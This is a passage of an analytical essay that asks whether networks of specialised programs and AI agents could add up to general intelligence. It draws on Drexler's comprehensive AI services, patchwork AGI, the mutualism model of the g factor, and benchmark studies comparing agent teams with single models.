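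Gharbawi could reply that software also undergoes selection. He says that in a distributed system useful behaviours spread while obsolete ones fade. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* uses a similar "selectionist logic" to explain how selfish individuals could organise themselves into a more intelligent whole. Firms do get rid of programs that lose them money, but each firm judges a program by what it does for that firm, which favours good stock and pricing programs rather than a good network. There is also only one internet, so selection cannot act between competing internets as it does between ant colonies. The comparison works better for firms, since a furniture retailer whose connected systems work badly may go bankrupt while its rivals survive, but the market still rewards retailers for selling furniture rather than for intelligence.

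Gharbawi also regards human societies as distributed thinking systems, and they have achieved things that no individual could. But their members are already generally intelligent, so societies cannot show how general ability would arise from narrow parts. Some critics fear that a distributed AGI would split into subsystems with conflicting goals, and Gharbawi replies that societies cope with such conflicts through shared norms and institutions. This reply has the same problem, because people can work out norms by understanding one another's aims and arguing about them. If the retailer's pricing program keeps creating orders that its delivery program cannot fulfil, the two programs cannot resolve the conflict unless somebody builds a way for them to do it.

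Gharbawi's examples from AI are more relevant, because in some of them the parts did learn to work together. He cites research in which simple agents developed collective behaviour that nobody had explicitly programmed, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, in which several specialised agents together reached expert level at the strategy game StarCraft II. These results support the premise that joined parts can have new abilities. But DeepMind chose the game and trained the agents to win it, and the resulting system could play only StarCraft. Gharbawi grants that his examples lack the agency needed for general intelligence, and he offers them only as a "conceptual foundation" for imagining a distributed AGI. That is a reasonable use of them, but they don't show that such an AGI is likely.

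### What the word "emergence" leaves out

Saying that intelligence will "emerge" from a network does not explain what would produce it. Weird Things' *looking for a ghost in the machine* (2009) describes the frustration of a blogger who had asked exactly how a machine would spontaneously become self-aware. Readers told him how far technology had come and how soon machines would be smarter than people, but none gave specifics.

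The ant trail is also emergent, but we can explain it by describing what each ant does. That explanation lets us work out what would happen if the details were different. If the scent never faded, for example, the ants would keep marching to places where the food had run out. A theory of the intelligent internet should similarly let us predict which networks would become intelligent and which would not. A large number of connections is not a sufficient criterion, because the telephone network had vast numbers of them long before the Web existed and only carried calls.

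Goertzel expected the programs on the Web to lock into a "strange attractor", a pattern of activity that a system stays within without ever exactly repeating itself. This pattern would include forms of memory and thought that nobody had programmed into any of the parts. To explain how, he developed the psynet model, which treats a mind as a community of "magicians", processes that can transform one another into new processes. He claimed that the model shows how agents on the Web would have to interact for a mind to form. He admitted that no one had demonstrated the model in any specific and definitive way, but he considered it consistent with what was known about minds.

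He made a better argument for the importance of size, which was that some processes are inefficient in a small system but become vastly more efficient once the system passes a certain threshold. A method of learning from examples might be useless with a hundred examples but excellent with a billion. If so, small experiments would give little warning of what a large network could do. But the network must already contain such a process, so a billion sales records will not help a stock program that cannot learn from them.

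This answer to the objection weakens the original claim, because the more precisely Goertzel specifies how the parts must interact, the more his World Wide Brain resembles an engineering project. He says that people could design software to help the Web become intelligent, and anyone who installed it for that reason would intend that result.

### Whether a network could have goals of its own

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology that no amount of computing will produce a real agent. His definition of general intelligence includes the ability to set one's own goals. Living things have this ability, he says, because they are autopoietic, meaning they make themselves. A cell's enzymes help build its other parts, which in turn help build the enzymes. The cell's most basic goal, to go on existing, comes from this circular organisation. A program's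 goals come from whoever wrote it or uses it, even if they convey those goals indirectly, such as through a huge set of training data.

Arthur's definition puts the bacterium he used as an example in the same category as the airline's computers. Jaeger would put them in different categories, because the bacterium swims towards food to keep itself alive, whereas the computers rebook passengers on behalf of an airline. He adds that making a program bigger will not change this, because agency is "a matter of organization". Goertzel expected a Web mind within decades, while Jaeger thinks true AGI is extremely unlikely on anything like present computers, but they agree that size is not enough.

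Jaeger also argues that algorithms operate in a "small world", in which someone has already defined every problem, while organisms have to work out what their problems are from scarce and misleading information. The airline's software had this limitation in the volcanic ash case. But the argument is less convincing for language models. A model asked how to get stranded passengers home may well suggest a coach to the ferry port, even though nobody listed that option for it. Jaeger would call this mimicry, since the model learned from what people had written, but the suggestion would still work.

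The disagreement is mainly about whether general intelligence requires goals of one's own. The retailer's network could pass the test of the new customs rule without them, since the retailer would still set the goal of delivering sofas. Employees also pursue goals that other people set. Jaeger could answer that employees, unlike programs, can refuse, but the ability to refuse is not what makes someone good at solving problems.

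Jaeger's full argument counts against deliberate AGI projects as much as accidental ones. He predicts that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. A more modest version of his argument is a bigger problem for accidental AGI, because an AI laboratory can at least give its model a broad goal, such as helping with whatever a user asks. No one gives the retailer's network an overall goal, and each program has only its own target. When the customs rules change, the stock program may go on meeting its target while half the deliveries become illegal. The network can't solve that problem unless some part of it first identifies it.

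Some objections to the idea of an internet that wakes up are about consciousness, which Kelly distinguishes from intelligence. He presumes that a rat is smart without having much self-awareness, and says that the cloud could do everything he predicts for it at the smart level without being conscious. The question in Weird Things about self-awareness is therefore a good one to ask about his highest level, consciousness, but doesn't affect the smart level below it.

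### One missing ingredient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a weaker version of the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, includes his remarks on the internet in a section on networks of people, which become more capable as they get better at communicating, aligning incentives and pooling information. Bostrom asks whether the internet could do more than support such a network and come to house a single, unified intellect.

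In this version, the network needs engineered improvements as well as connection. These accumulate until it has abundant computing power and everything else it needs except one crucial ingredient. When someone adds the "final missing constituent", the system might "blaze up with superintelligence". Bostrom calls this "at least conceivable", which means only that it is possible.

He describes the network as "supersaturated" with resources. A supersaturated solution of sugar holds more sugar than it normally could. The sugar can stay dissolved until someone drops in a small crystal, and then much of it may crystallise around that crystal. Similarly, a small change to a network could have a very large effect if years of other people's work had prepared the network for it.

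This avoids some of the difficulties of the older forecasts. Engineers fit the components to one another as they improve them, which is part of what selection and learning do for ants and neurons. It also allows for a sudden change after a long period without visible progress. If general ability depends on having every component at once, then one missing component keeps it at zero however good the others are, as with the product of GPT-5's ten scores. Supplying that component would suddenly change the result. But if two components were missing, supplying one would achieve nothing, and nobody could tell from the outside how many were left. This makes the idea hard to test, because each year that the internet fails to become intelligent could be explained by one component still being missing.

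Whether the result would be unintended depends on the ingredient. If it is a shared memory that an engineer installs only to reduce late deliveries, the result is an accident, as with the better orchestrator. If it is a general learning method that a laboratory developed to build AGI, the network would contribute data and tools, but most of its generality would come from a part designed to be general. The protocols that connect language models to business software look more like the second case, since their flexibility comes from the model.

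## Whether many specialised programs can add up to a general one

A collection of specialised programs might become general if something organised it well, but connecting machines is not enough to make them intelligent. The only organisation in the furniture retailer's network is the links that staff added to save time. Several writers have tried to describe what better organisation would look like. Their accounts are a good test of the premises that joined parts can have abilities no single part has and that those abilities can become general.

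### Services that develop other services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI could take the form of a growing set of services rather than a single artificial mind. Each service would do a task, such as translating a page, recognising a face or planning a route, for a person or another service. He called the end point "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a collection broad enough to do almost any task, including developing new services.

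Drexler gives the example of a translation service. It might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to choose the right words, but it would only turn one text into another and then stop. It would need no plans of its own. In a talk at the EA Global conference, he said that "comprehensive" plays the same role in his term as "general" does in AGI, and that he wanted a different term because people who say AGI usually mean an agent.

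Drexler expects such a collection because he assumes that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks, a little at a time. These include the tasks of AI research, and automating those will speed up further advances. His starting assumption grants most of what is in dispute, since software that could do every human task would be general in some form. Drexler adds that software could become general one service at a time, without anyone building a general agent.

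He thought specialisation had lasting advantages. In a chemical company, the chemists, accountants and engineers can train at the same time because their subjects have little to do with one another, and he expected the same to hold for machines. He found it "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. A month after his report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. Single models that grew out of that work now translate, write programs and answer legal questions, so covering many subjects does not require separate systems in the way he supposed. Separate systems may still be a cheaper way to cover them.

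Drexler also explained how a collection of services could handle whatever task it was given. He imagined a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. French-to-English translation is next to Spanish-to-English and far from face recognition. The system would turn the description of a task into a list of numbers giving its position in this space, as shopping sites already do with products and customers, and then choose the service with the nearest position. To show that this search can be very fast, he cited an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million positions in milliseconds.

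Some tasks would fall outside what the existing services can do. For those, Drexler proposed a second layer of systems that train a new service on demand, which would be slow and expensive the first time. Automated research systems would support this layer by trying out different designs, training methods and data. When the new customs rule came in, the collection could make a suitable planner if it didn't already have one.

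This comes close to meeting Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Drexler's slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) state that "automated service development is general intelligence". But if so, most of the generality comes from the layer that develops services. The retailer and thousands of other firms might well produce the tiles for commercial reasons, without aiming for AGI, but it is much harder to see how they would accidentally produce a system that can develop a service for any gap.

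Drexler answers that the development layer would also consist of narrower services, such as one that recommends a design and another that selects an algorithm. That may be right, but somebody would still have to combine them into a research process that works on tasks nobody has specified yet. He also expects people to guide the process, and he describes his model as partly a recommendation. CAIS is therefore a reason to think that general ability could be spread across many systems, but it is less informative about whether this could happen unintentionally.

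### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev and colleagues name Drexler as a forerunner but are more concerned with a network that nobody planned. In a patchwork AGI, general ability first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. An agent that cannot do a task delegates it to one with more skill or better tools. If no agent can do the whole task, the agents split it into parts, restate it or work on it together. This helps, for example, when one model cannot take in enough text at once or has no access to a database.

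They illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and asks Agent B, which can search the web, to find market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses these figures and the market news to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. None of the four could produce the report alone. D, for example, can analyse the figures but has no way of getting them.

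As with the Chinese loan app, the ability is new, but whoever set up the agents presumably intended it. The system also depends heavily on A. Suppose the client asks instead whether the company would survive losing its biggest customer. The filings may not name that customer, in which case a good analyst might look for the name in court records or the trade press. B, C and D could do all the searching, reading and arithmetic, but only if A included that search in its plan.

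The economic argument for specialised agents is that the best models cost too much for most tasks. Suppose the best general model costs 50p for each invoice it processes, a specialised model costs 2p, and a router, which decides where each invoice goes, costs 1p. If the router sends 95 invoices out of 100 to the specialised model and the five unusual ones to the general model, processing all 100 costs £5.40 instead of £50. Tomašev and colleagues add that specialised models may remain slightly cheaper even if the best models become much cheaper. That is plausible, but specialised models reduce the total cost only if they save more than the router costs. If the general model's price fell to 3p per invoice, using it for all 100 would cost £3, while using the router and both models would cost £3.05.

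Specialised models are cheap because they handle routine work. The router passes anything unfamiliar, such as the five strange invoices, to the most general model it has. The economic case is therefore for adding cheap specialists around a general model, not for replacing it.

Agents may also become specialised without anyone training a separate model for each job. Tomašev and colleagues point to scaffolding, the instructions and control programs that developers put around a model. Scaffolding that takes a model through the steps of a tax return may make it better at tax and worse at other tasks. Two firms could therefore start with the same model and build agents with different strengths, which would give the agents something to trade.

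*Position* (2026), which calls systems of agents a foreseeable path to AGI, makes a more theoretical argument. It takes the "no free lunch" theorem to show that no intelligence can do perfectly on every conceivable task, and concludes that it is better to split tasks into pieces for agents with different built-in biases. But the theorem also applies to a router with its specialists, because together they are a single method for handling tasks. Such a team could suit the tasks that people actually have better than one large model does, but only if it splits and routes them well.

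### What fifty tools can do

The number of ways to combine programs grows very quickly. If a tool can appear more than once, 50 tools can form 125,000 different three-step procedures (50 × 50 × 50) and 6.25 million four-step ones. Adding one more tool creates 7,651 new three-step procedures. A medium-sized firm's software could easily allow more procedures than anyone could list, and some of them might do useful things that nobody had in mind when buying it.

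Most of the chains would not work, though. A program that reads invoices cannot use the output of one that identifies voices. If only five of the 50 tools can use any given tool's output, the 125,000 chains shrink to 1,250, and many of those will be pointless, such as translating a price list into French and back.

A large stock of possible procedures is easy to get, but it becomes general ability only if the system can find the right procedure for a new task and carry it out reliably. Agent D can run code, and with enough time and memory a computer can carry out any procedure that a programmer can write down exactly. In that sense D by itself already has an unlimited range, so someone could object that even 1,250 is too pessimistic. But nobody thinks that a computer with no programs on it is generally intelligent, because someone still has to work out which program would solve the problem.

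### How errors build up along a chain

A chain fails if any step fails and nobody corrects it. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all succeed is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 82 per cent. For the chain to work nine times out of ten, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

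A mistake near the start can also be hard to see by the end. Suppose the financial report gives the company's figures in thousands, and Agent C reads them as millions. Agent D compares the company with its competitors and does the arithmetic correctly. Agent A then writes a fluent report that makes the company, a small furniture maker, look a thousand times larger than it is.

Agents can check each step and retry it if the check finds a mistake. If the check catches every mistake and the agent retries once, a step that works 95 per cent of the time becomes one that works 99.75 per cent of the time, and the chain of 20 steps succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. But if the check catches only half the mistakes, the chain succeeds about 59 per cent of the time. More retries hardly help, because an agent has no reason to repeat a step that has passed its check.

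The result then depends on how good the checks are, which varies a great deal between tasks. A programmer can test code by running it. An accountant can check that the items add up to the total, but this would not catch C's mistake, because figures that are all a thousand times too large still add up. A really new task may have no check until someone understands it well enough to devise one.

The assumption that steps fail independently is also doubtful, since failures may cluster on the same hard tasks. In the extreme case, all 20 steps would fail together on one task in 20 and all succeed on the rest, so the chain would work 95 per cent of the time instead of 36. But retrying would not help, because the agents would fail the hard task again. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that digital agents may be copies of one model, which makes them less likely to work against one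 another. Copies are also likely to share the same blind spots, however, so a copy of Agent C asked to check Agent C's figures may miss the errors in them.

Errors therefore limit how long a chain can be, but better models and checks can keep raising that limit, so errors are not a reason to think a patchwork AGI is impossible.

### Finding the right chain

Choosing the chain is a more serious difficulty, because even if every step worked perfectly, the network would have to pick one chain from all those available. It could try all 125,000 three-step chains in about 87 days at a minute each. For ten steps there are nearly 98 quadrillion chains, and trying a million of them every second would take about 3,100 years. In both cases it would also need a way to recognise success.

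Something therefore has to narrow the choice. For a familiar task, the system can repeat what worked before, but for an unfamiliar one it has to work out what the task requires and which tools could supply it. That ability is close to general intelligence. If the orchestrator can do this for any task, it is the general part, and the specialised programs are its tools. The network would then be general because somebody had put a general component into it.

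Drexler's method of choosing the nearest service would avoid this if it worked for new tasks. But a request to deliver sofas under the new customs rule looks almost exactly like last week's requests, so the nearest service is the old delivery planner, whose plans now break the law. To choose a different service, the system would have to take into account what the rule means for deliveries.

He does have an example in which the choosing seems to need less understanding. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts shared a design, and during training they came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them. So a division of labour can arise unplanned, and there is no reason to suppose the managing component could have translated a sentence by itself. But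 the developers trained the managing component and the experts together, on one kind of task. The retailer's programs come from different suppliers, and no one has trained them together.

People find choosing difficult too. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Gick and Holyoak asked participants how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The participants had already read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that arrive by different roads. Only three out of 15 found the solution in one version of the experiment, but everyone found it in another version, where the experimenters told participants to use the story as a hint.

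Kilov uses results like this to argue against the complexity scientist David Krakauer and his co-authors John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. They hold that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when a physicist applies one inverse square law to gravity, light and electric charge. On their view, a vast assembly of different calculators would not be intelligent. Kilov replies that most human thinking would fail this standard too. Radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding the hidden figure in a Where's Waldo picture. When a new tax law replaced an old one, expert accountants had more trouble applying it than novices did. Experts seem flexible, he argues, mostly because they have stored so many patterns that little is new to them. He concludes that if we call such people intelligent, we should also accept an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of specialised modules,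 as a general intelligence.

This is a good argument against demanding elegance from a machine. If the retailer's network could handle any problem, it would hardly matter that it used a million separate tricks. The argument is less helpful in explaining how the network would become that capable. Kilov agrees that people can learn to apply an abstract idea in a new field, and says they usually do it by learning more about that field. An accountant baffled by the new law can study it. An archipelago of programs would need a way to add new ones, such as Drexler's development layer. The tumour experiment also shows that having the right procedure in storage helps little unless something connects it to the problem, as the experimenters' hint did and an orchestrator would have to do.

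Kilov mentions one process that relies less on understanding. According to a theory of creativity he discusses, people come up with ideas partly blindly, then keep those that turn out to work. Agents could do the same with chains of tools. Someone or something has to decide which ideas to keep, so the method works best where results are quick and cheap to judge. A network could learn by trial and error which web page sells more sofas, but learning customs law this way would be unwise because officials could seize a lorry each time it got the law wrong.

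### Markets and referrals

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork AGI might not need a central orchestrator, because agents could buy skills from one another in a market. Suppose the retailer's delivery agent offers £200 for a delivery plan that complies with the new customs rule. Specialised agents across the internet can bid for the work, and nobody needs to know in advance which of them can do it.

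However, the buyer must know what to ask for, and somebody must judge the work it receives. Ten agents may each claim to have a lawful plan. Their reputations would help if they had done this kind of work before, but no agent has a record of complying with a rule that came into force overnight. Tomašev and colleagues note that a simple automatic contract cannot assess the quality of complex work. They propose an "AI judge" that would read the work and the contract and decide whether the agent had met its terms. To do this for any task, the judge would need much the same breadth of understanding as the orchestrator it was helping to replace.

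Markets reduce the difficulty when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A firm that needs a shorter delivery route can measure every route it is offered without knowing how the bidders found them. But a market is a poor substitute for understanding when no one can judge the quality of what is being sold.

Agents could also find one another directly, using published descriptions of what each can do. This spreads the work of choosing who handles a task over many agents. None of them needs to understand the whole task, as long as each can recognise a neighbour better placed to handle it. A warehouse worker may not understand a letter about import duties, but she knows to give it to the office manager, who knows to send it to a customs broker who can answer it.

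However, the warehouse worker has to recognise that the letter is not about furniture, and software that cannot do so will file it under furniture. Each referral can also go wrong. If each agent picks a suitable neighbour 90 per cent of the time, four referrals in a row succeed about 66 per cent of the time. And referrals work only if some agent can do the task. If no existing agent can deal with the new rule, they will keep passing the letter to one another.

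These replies weaken the objection about the orchestrator, because understanding need not sit in one place and no single part needs all of it. But they only move the need for understanding to buyers, judges and agents that make referrals. Tomašev and colleagues seem to accept something like this when they describe AGI as a mature economy of agents in which people's main role is "orchestration and verification". Those jobs most need general understanding, and if people do them, the network already contains general intelligence in the form of those people. They recognise this problem and say that human involvement arguably makes the idea trivial, unless people do only narrow tasks while the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

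A patchwork AGI is still possible between these extremes, because an orchestrator can be broad without being an AGI. A film director has to know what a good set, score and costume would contribute, but does not have to be able to build, compose or sew. Similarly, a language model might be good at understanding requests and dividing them up but unable to remember last month's work, read a technical drawing or do long calculations reliably. With a database, a vision program and a calculator, it might do almost everything a person can, although neither the model nor any of the tools could do so alone. This system would be a patchwork AGI by Tomašev and colleagues' definition, but it would not show that narrow programs add up to a general one, because the language model would be nearly general already. The retailer's original four programs include no such component, and installing more programs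 of the same kind offers no clear route to general ability.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In the cases discussed so far, something else combined the programs without changing them. A theory from psychology suggests that parts might also improve one another, and that this could produce something resembling general intelligence without any general component.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a single general factor, called *g*. Many researchers have since tried to identify *g* with some property of the brain, such as its size or processing speed, but no candidate is generally accepted. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that there may be no common cause. In this theory, called mutualism, abilities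 start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory can help a child develop better strategies for solving problems, which in turn let her use her memory more efficiently.

They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that affect one another's numbers. For each ability *i*, the equation is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities *j*. The left-hand side is the speed at which ability xᵢ is changing. The number aᵢ sets how fast it can grow, and Kᵢ is its capacity, the level it would reach by itself. The first term on the right makes the ability grow quickly and then level off as it approaches that capacity. The second term adds the help it gets from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability *j* gives to ability *i*.

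The simplest case has two abilities, say vocabulary and reasoning, each with a capacity of 1 and each helping the other grow with a strength of 0.3. Because the two are alike, they settle at the same level x. Growth stops when 1 − x + 0.3x = 0, so x = 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Both abilities end up about 43 per cent higher than they would alone. At a strength of 1 or more, no positive x satisfies the equation and both abilities grow for ever, which van der Maas and colleagues call unrealistic.

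To see how this produces a general factor, suppose one child has a capacity of 1.2 for vocabulary and the usual 1 for reasoning. Her vocabulary settles at about 1.65, which also raises her reasoning from 1.43 to 1.49. Similarly, an unusually high capacity for reasoning would improve another child's vocabulary. Across many such children, vocabulary and reasoning have a correlation of about 0.55 (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), even if the underlying capacities are uncorrelated.

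Van der Maas and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation of 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. With unrelated capacities and no help between abilities, the correlations were close to zero. When they let each ability help every other a little, the correlations rose to about 0.5, and a standard statistical analysis found one general factor. They got nearly the same result when they removed the help and made the capacities correlated, as a real *g* would make them. We therefore cannot tell from a general factor in test scores alone whether one common cause exists.

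There is some evidence for mutualism in real children. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) followed 227 children aged six to eight and found that a model in which vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow fitted better than the alternatives. This repeated the result of *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017), which covered late adolescence and early adulthood. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* found similar effects between the ages of seven and 13, including in children with a language disorder. The pattern has held up at several ages, but this doesn't prove that one ability causes the other to grow, since good teaching might improve both in turn.

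The theory does not imply that enough helpful connections between programs would produce general intelligence. It explains the general factor, which describes differences between people. Someone who ranks high on one test probably ranks high on another. A group of pocket calculators could show the same pattern if the faster ones were faster at both adding and dividing, but that would not make any calculator more general. A single network cannot show such a correlation, because there is nothing to rank it against.

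Language models show how the strength of a general factor can change separately from general ability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed models' test scores as if the models were people. Among 19 models with scores on five tests, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people. This is partly because the models came out over several years, and the early ones did badly on all the tests while the later ones did well. On a set of four tests, the share was 92 per cent for models released in the year to March 2024 and 64 per cent for those released from September 2024. The later group had only four models, too few to confirm a change, but they included some of the best in his sample. The general factor may therefore have been weakening as the models became more capable.

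Mutualism also requires parts that can grow. In the equation, the growth rate aᵢ multiplies both terms, including the one for help from other abilities, so if aᵢ is zero, the ability never changes, however much help is available. Ordinary business software has a growth rate of zero in this sense. A better sales forecast may help the retailer's stock program order the right number of sofas more often, but the program itself has not improved and would make the same mistakes as before if given a bad forecast.

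Programs that keep learning from data are closer to the children. If the retailer regularly retrained its pricing and stock programs on each other's results, each might improve as the other did. But they could also make each other worse. The pricing program might learn to discount whatever the warehouse has too much of, and the stock program might learn that discounted sofas sell well and order more. Van der Maas and colleagues found that the general factor still appeared in their simulations when about a fifth of the links between abilities were harmful, as long as most were helpful. Harmful links cost a firm money, which gives it some reason to remove them, so it is a real possibility that learning programs would improve each other.

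But the model's list of abilities is fixed from the start. Vocabulary and reasoning can raise each other from 1 to 1.43, but they do not create a third ability. Similarly, pricing and stock-control programs could make each other much better at selling sofas without either gaining any ability in customs law.

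## What happens when AI agents are put to work together

The furniture retailer's original programs cannot work out what an unfamiliar task requires, but an agent built on a language model can try. Such agents are therefore better suited to forming a patchwork AGI, and researchers have run many experiments in which several agents share a task. If a patchwork AGI is possible, a team of agents should sometimes complete tasks that its best member cannot complete alone.

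A team's good result can be misleading for two reasons, though. Teams usually use more computing power than a single agent, and that alone may explain why a team does better. A team may also be good at one kind of task and useless at another, in which case its ability is new but not general.

### Teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. Each model worked either as a single agent or in one of four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system simply joins their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The tools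 and instructions stayed the same throughout.

The table shows the average success rate of single agents and of the best kind of team for each set of tasks.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
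| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

Small differences in the software and command-line rows mean little, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 of those tasks. The contrast between finance and Minecraft is much too large to dismiss as chance. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3 per cent.

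Financial analysis divides up well. One agent can study news about regulation while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent had to do all this in turn and covered less material. In Minecraft tasks, by contrast, each step depends on the last. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent took three steps: it looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the crafting to another and an inventory check to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

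Centralised teams did 80.8 per cent better than single agents in finance but 50.3 per cent worse in Minecraft. Kim and colleagues could predict the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases they had held back for testing, using measurements such as the number of tools and how well a single agent did. Such predictions would help an engineer design a team for a known job. A network meant to handle any task would have to choose its own arrangement each time, which is much like choosing the right chain of tools.

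The study also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though teams might still help with harder ones.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total number of reasoning rounds, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The teams' strong result in finance therefore doesn't show that a team would outperform a single agent using the same number of tokens.

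### More agents or just more computing

A language model may give different answers to the same question. Asking it five times and taking the most common answer often works better than asking once, even though this involves no teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) argues in *PACE* that a fair test has to allow the single model these extra attempts. The paper reviews nine studies containing 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and use the most common answer. Against single models with several attempts or a matched budget, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

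Comparing a team of agents only with a single answer can make the team look better than it is, as figures from Choi and colleagues (2025), one of the nine studies, show. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model and a test, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5 per cent of the time. A simple vote among the five agents' opening answers, given before they had read one another's, was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the debate took more computation and made the result less accurate.

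Debate is expensive because every agent has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many separate answers one could buy with the tokens that a debate uses. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer together. With five agents, two rounds, and answers as long as the question (*r* = 0.5), this comes to 20, so the fair comparison is with a vote among 20 answers rather than five. With ten agents it comes to 65. Doubling the team has more than tripled the cost.

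The number of tokens agents use depends on how they share the work. In the app-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again. These token counts don't show whether eight agents could build an app that one could not.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams, giving both equal budgets of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The tasks required combining several facts, such as identifying a film's director and then finding out where she was born. Across three families of models, single agents did as well as the teams or better.

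Tran and Kiela's explanation starts from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. A colleague's summary of a customs rule, for example, can't contain more about the rule than the full text does. An agent that has the full text and uses it perfectly therefore gains no information from the summary. But real models use long texts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent starts to lose track of its material.

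According to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams can also help by dividing up material that is too long for one agent. The paper mentions teams that have designed new nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. That is an achievement, but we can't tell how much the teamwork contributed without comparing the teams with a single agent given the same budget and tools.

Teams have a clearer advantage when no single agent can have all the information. Suppose three furniture firms each have some sofas in stock, and a hotel wants 30. No firm will open its records to the others, but their agents could exchange messages to find out whether they can fill the order together. Networks of agents from different firms would face many problems like this, so experiments where every agent receives the same question may underestimate what such networks can do.

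However, agents can fail even when they hold all the necessary information between them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on puzzles that divide the evidence among the agents. Such puzzles usually give everyone some shared clues that point to a wrong answer, and the agents can find the right one only by combining their private clues. After debating, the agents did worse than if they had picked one of the four options at random.

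### How a team loses a right answer

Discussion can lower accuracy because agents that are right sometimes change their minds. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simple model of this, a wrong agent becomes right in each round with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. The agents' average accuracy then rises only if it is below

a / (a + b)

If *a* is 30 per cent and *b* is 10 per cent, the threshold is 75 per cent. Agents that start at 60 per cent accuracy reach 66 per cent after one round, while agents that start at 80 per cent fall to 78 per cent. The model leaves out the fact that real agents are probably more likely to switch when more of the others disagree with them. It still shows how the same switching rates can make a weak team more accurate and a strong team less so.

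*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four different models, chosen from a range that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored between 0.5 and 10.5 percentage points below their best member. Four of these gaps were two points or less, which is too small to be sure of with only 100 problems per test. But the teams made many more calls to their models than the best member did alone, without scoring higher on any test.

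The teams had more ability than they used. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the best member got 29 per cent right and the team got 28 per cent. At least one member was right on 47.5 per cent of the questions, though some of that is luck, since four guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer. When the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on each problem, its score rose to 36 per cent. With this help, teams beat their best member on four of the five tests.

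This is some of the best evidence that a group of agents can outperform all its members. But the researchers knew whom to recommend because they had already marked the members' answers. A network that faces a new customs rule would have no such advice, so it would again depend on an orchestrator or judge that understands the rule.

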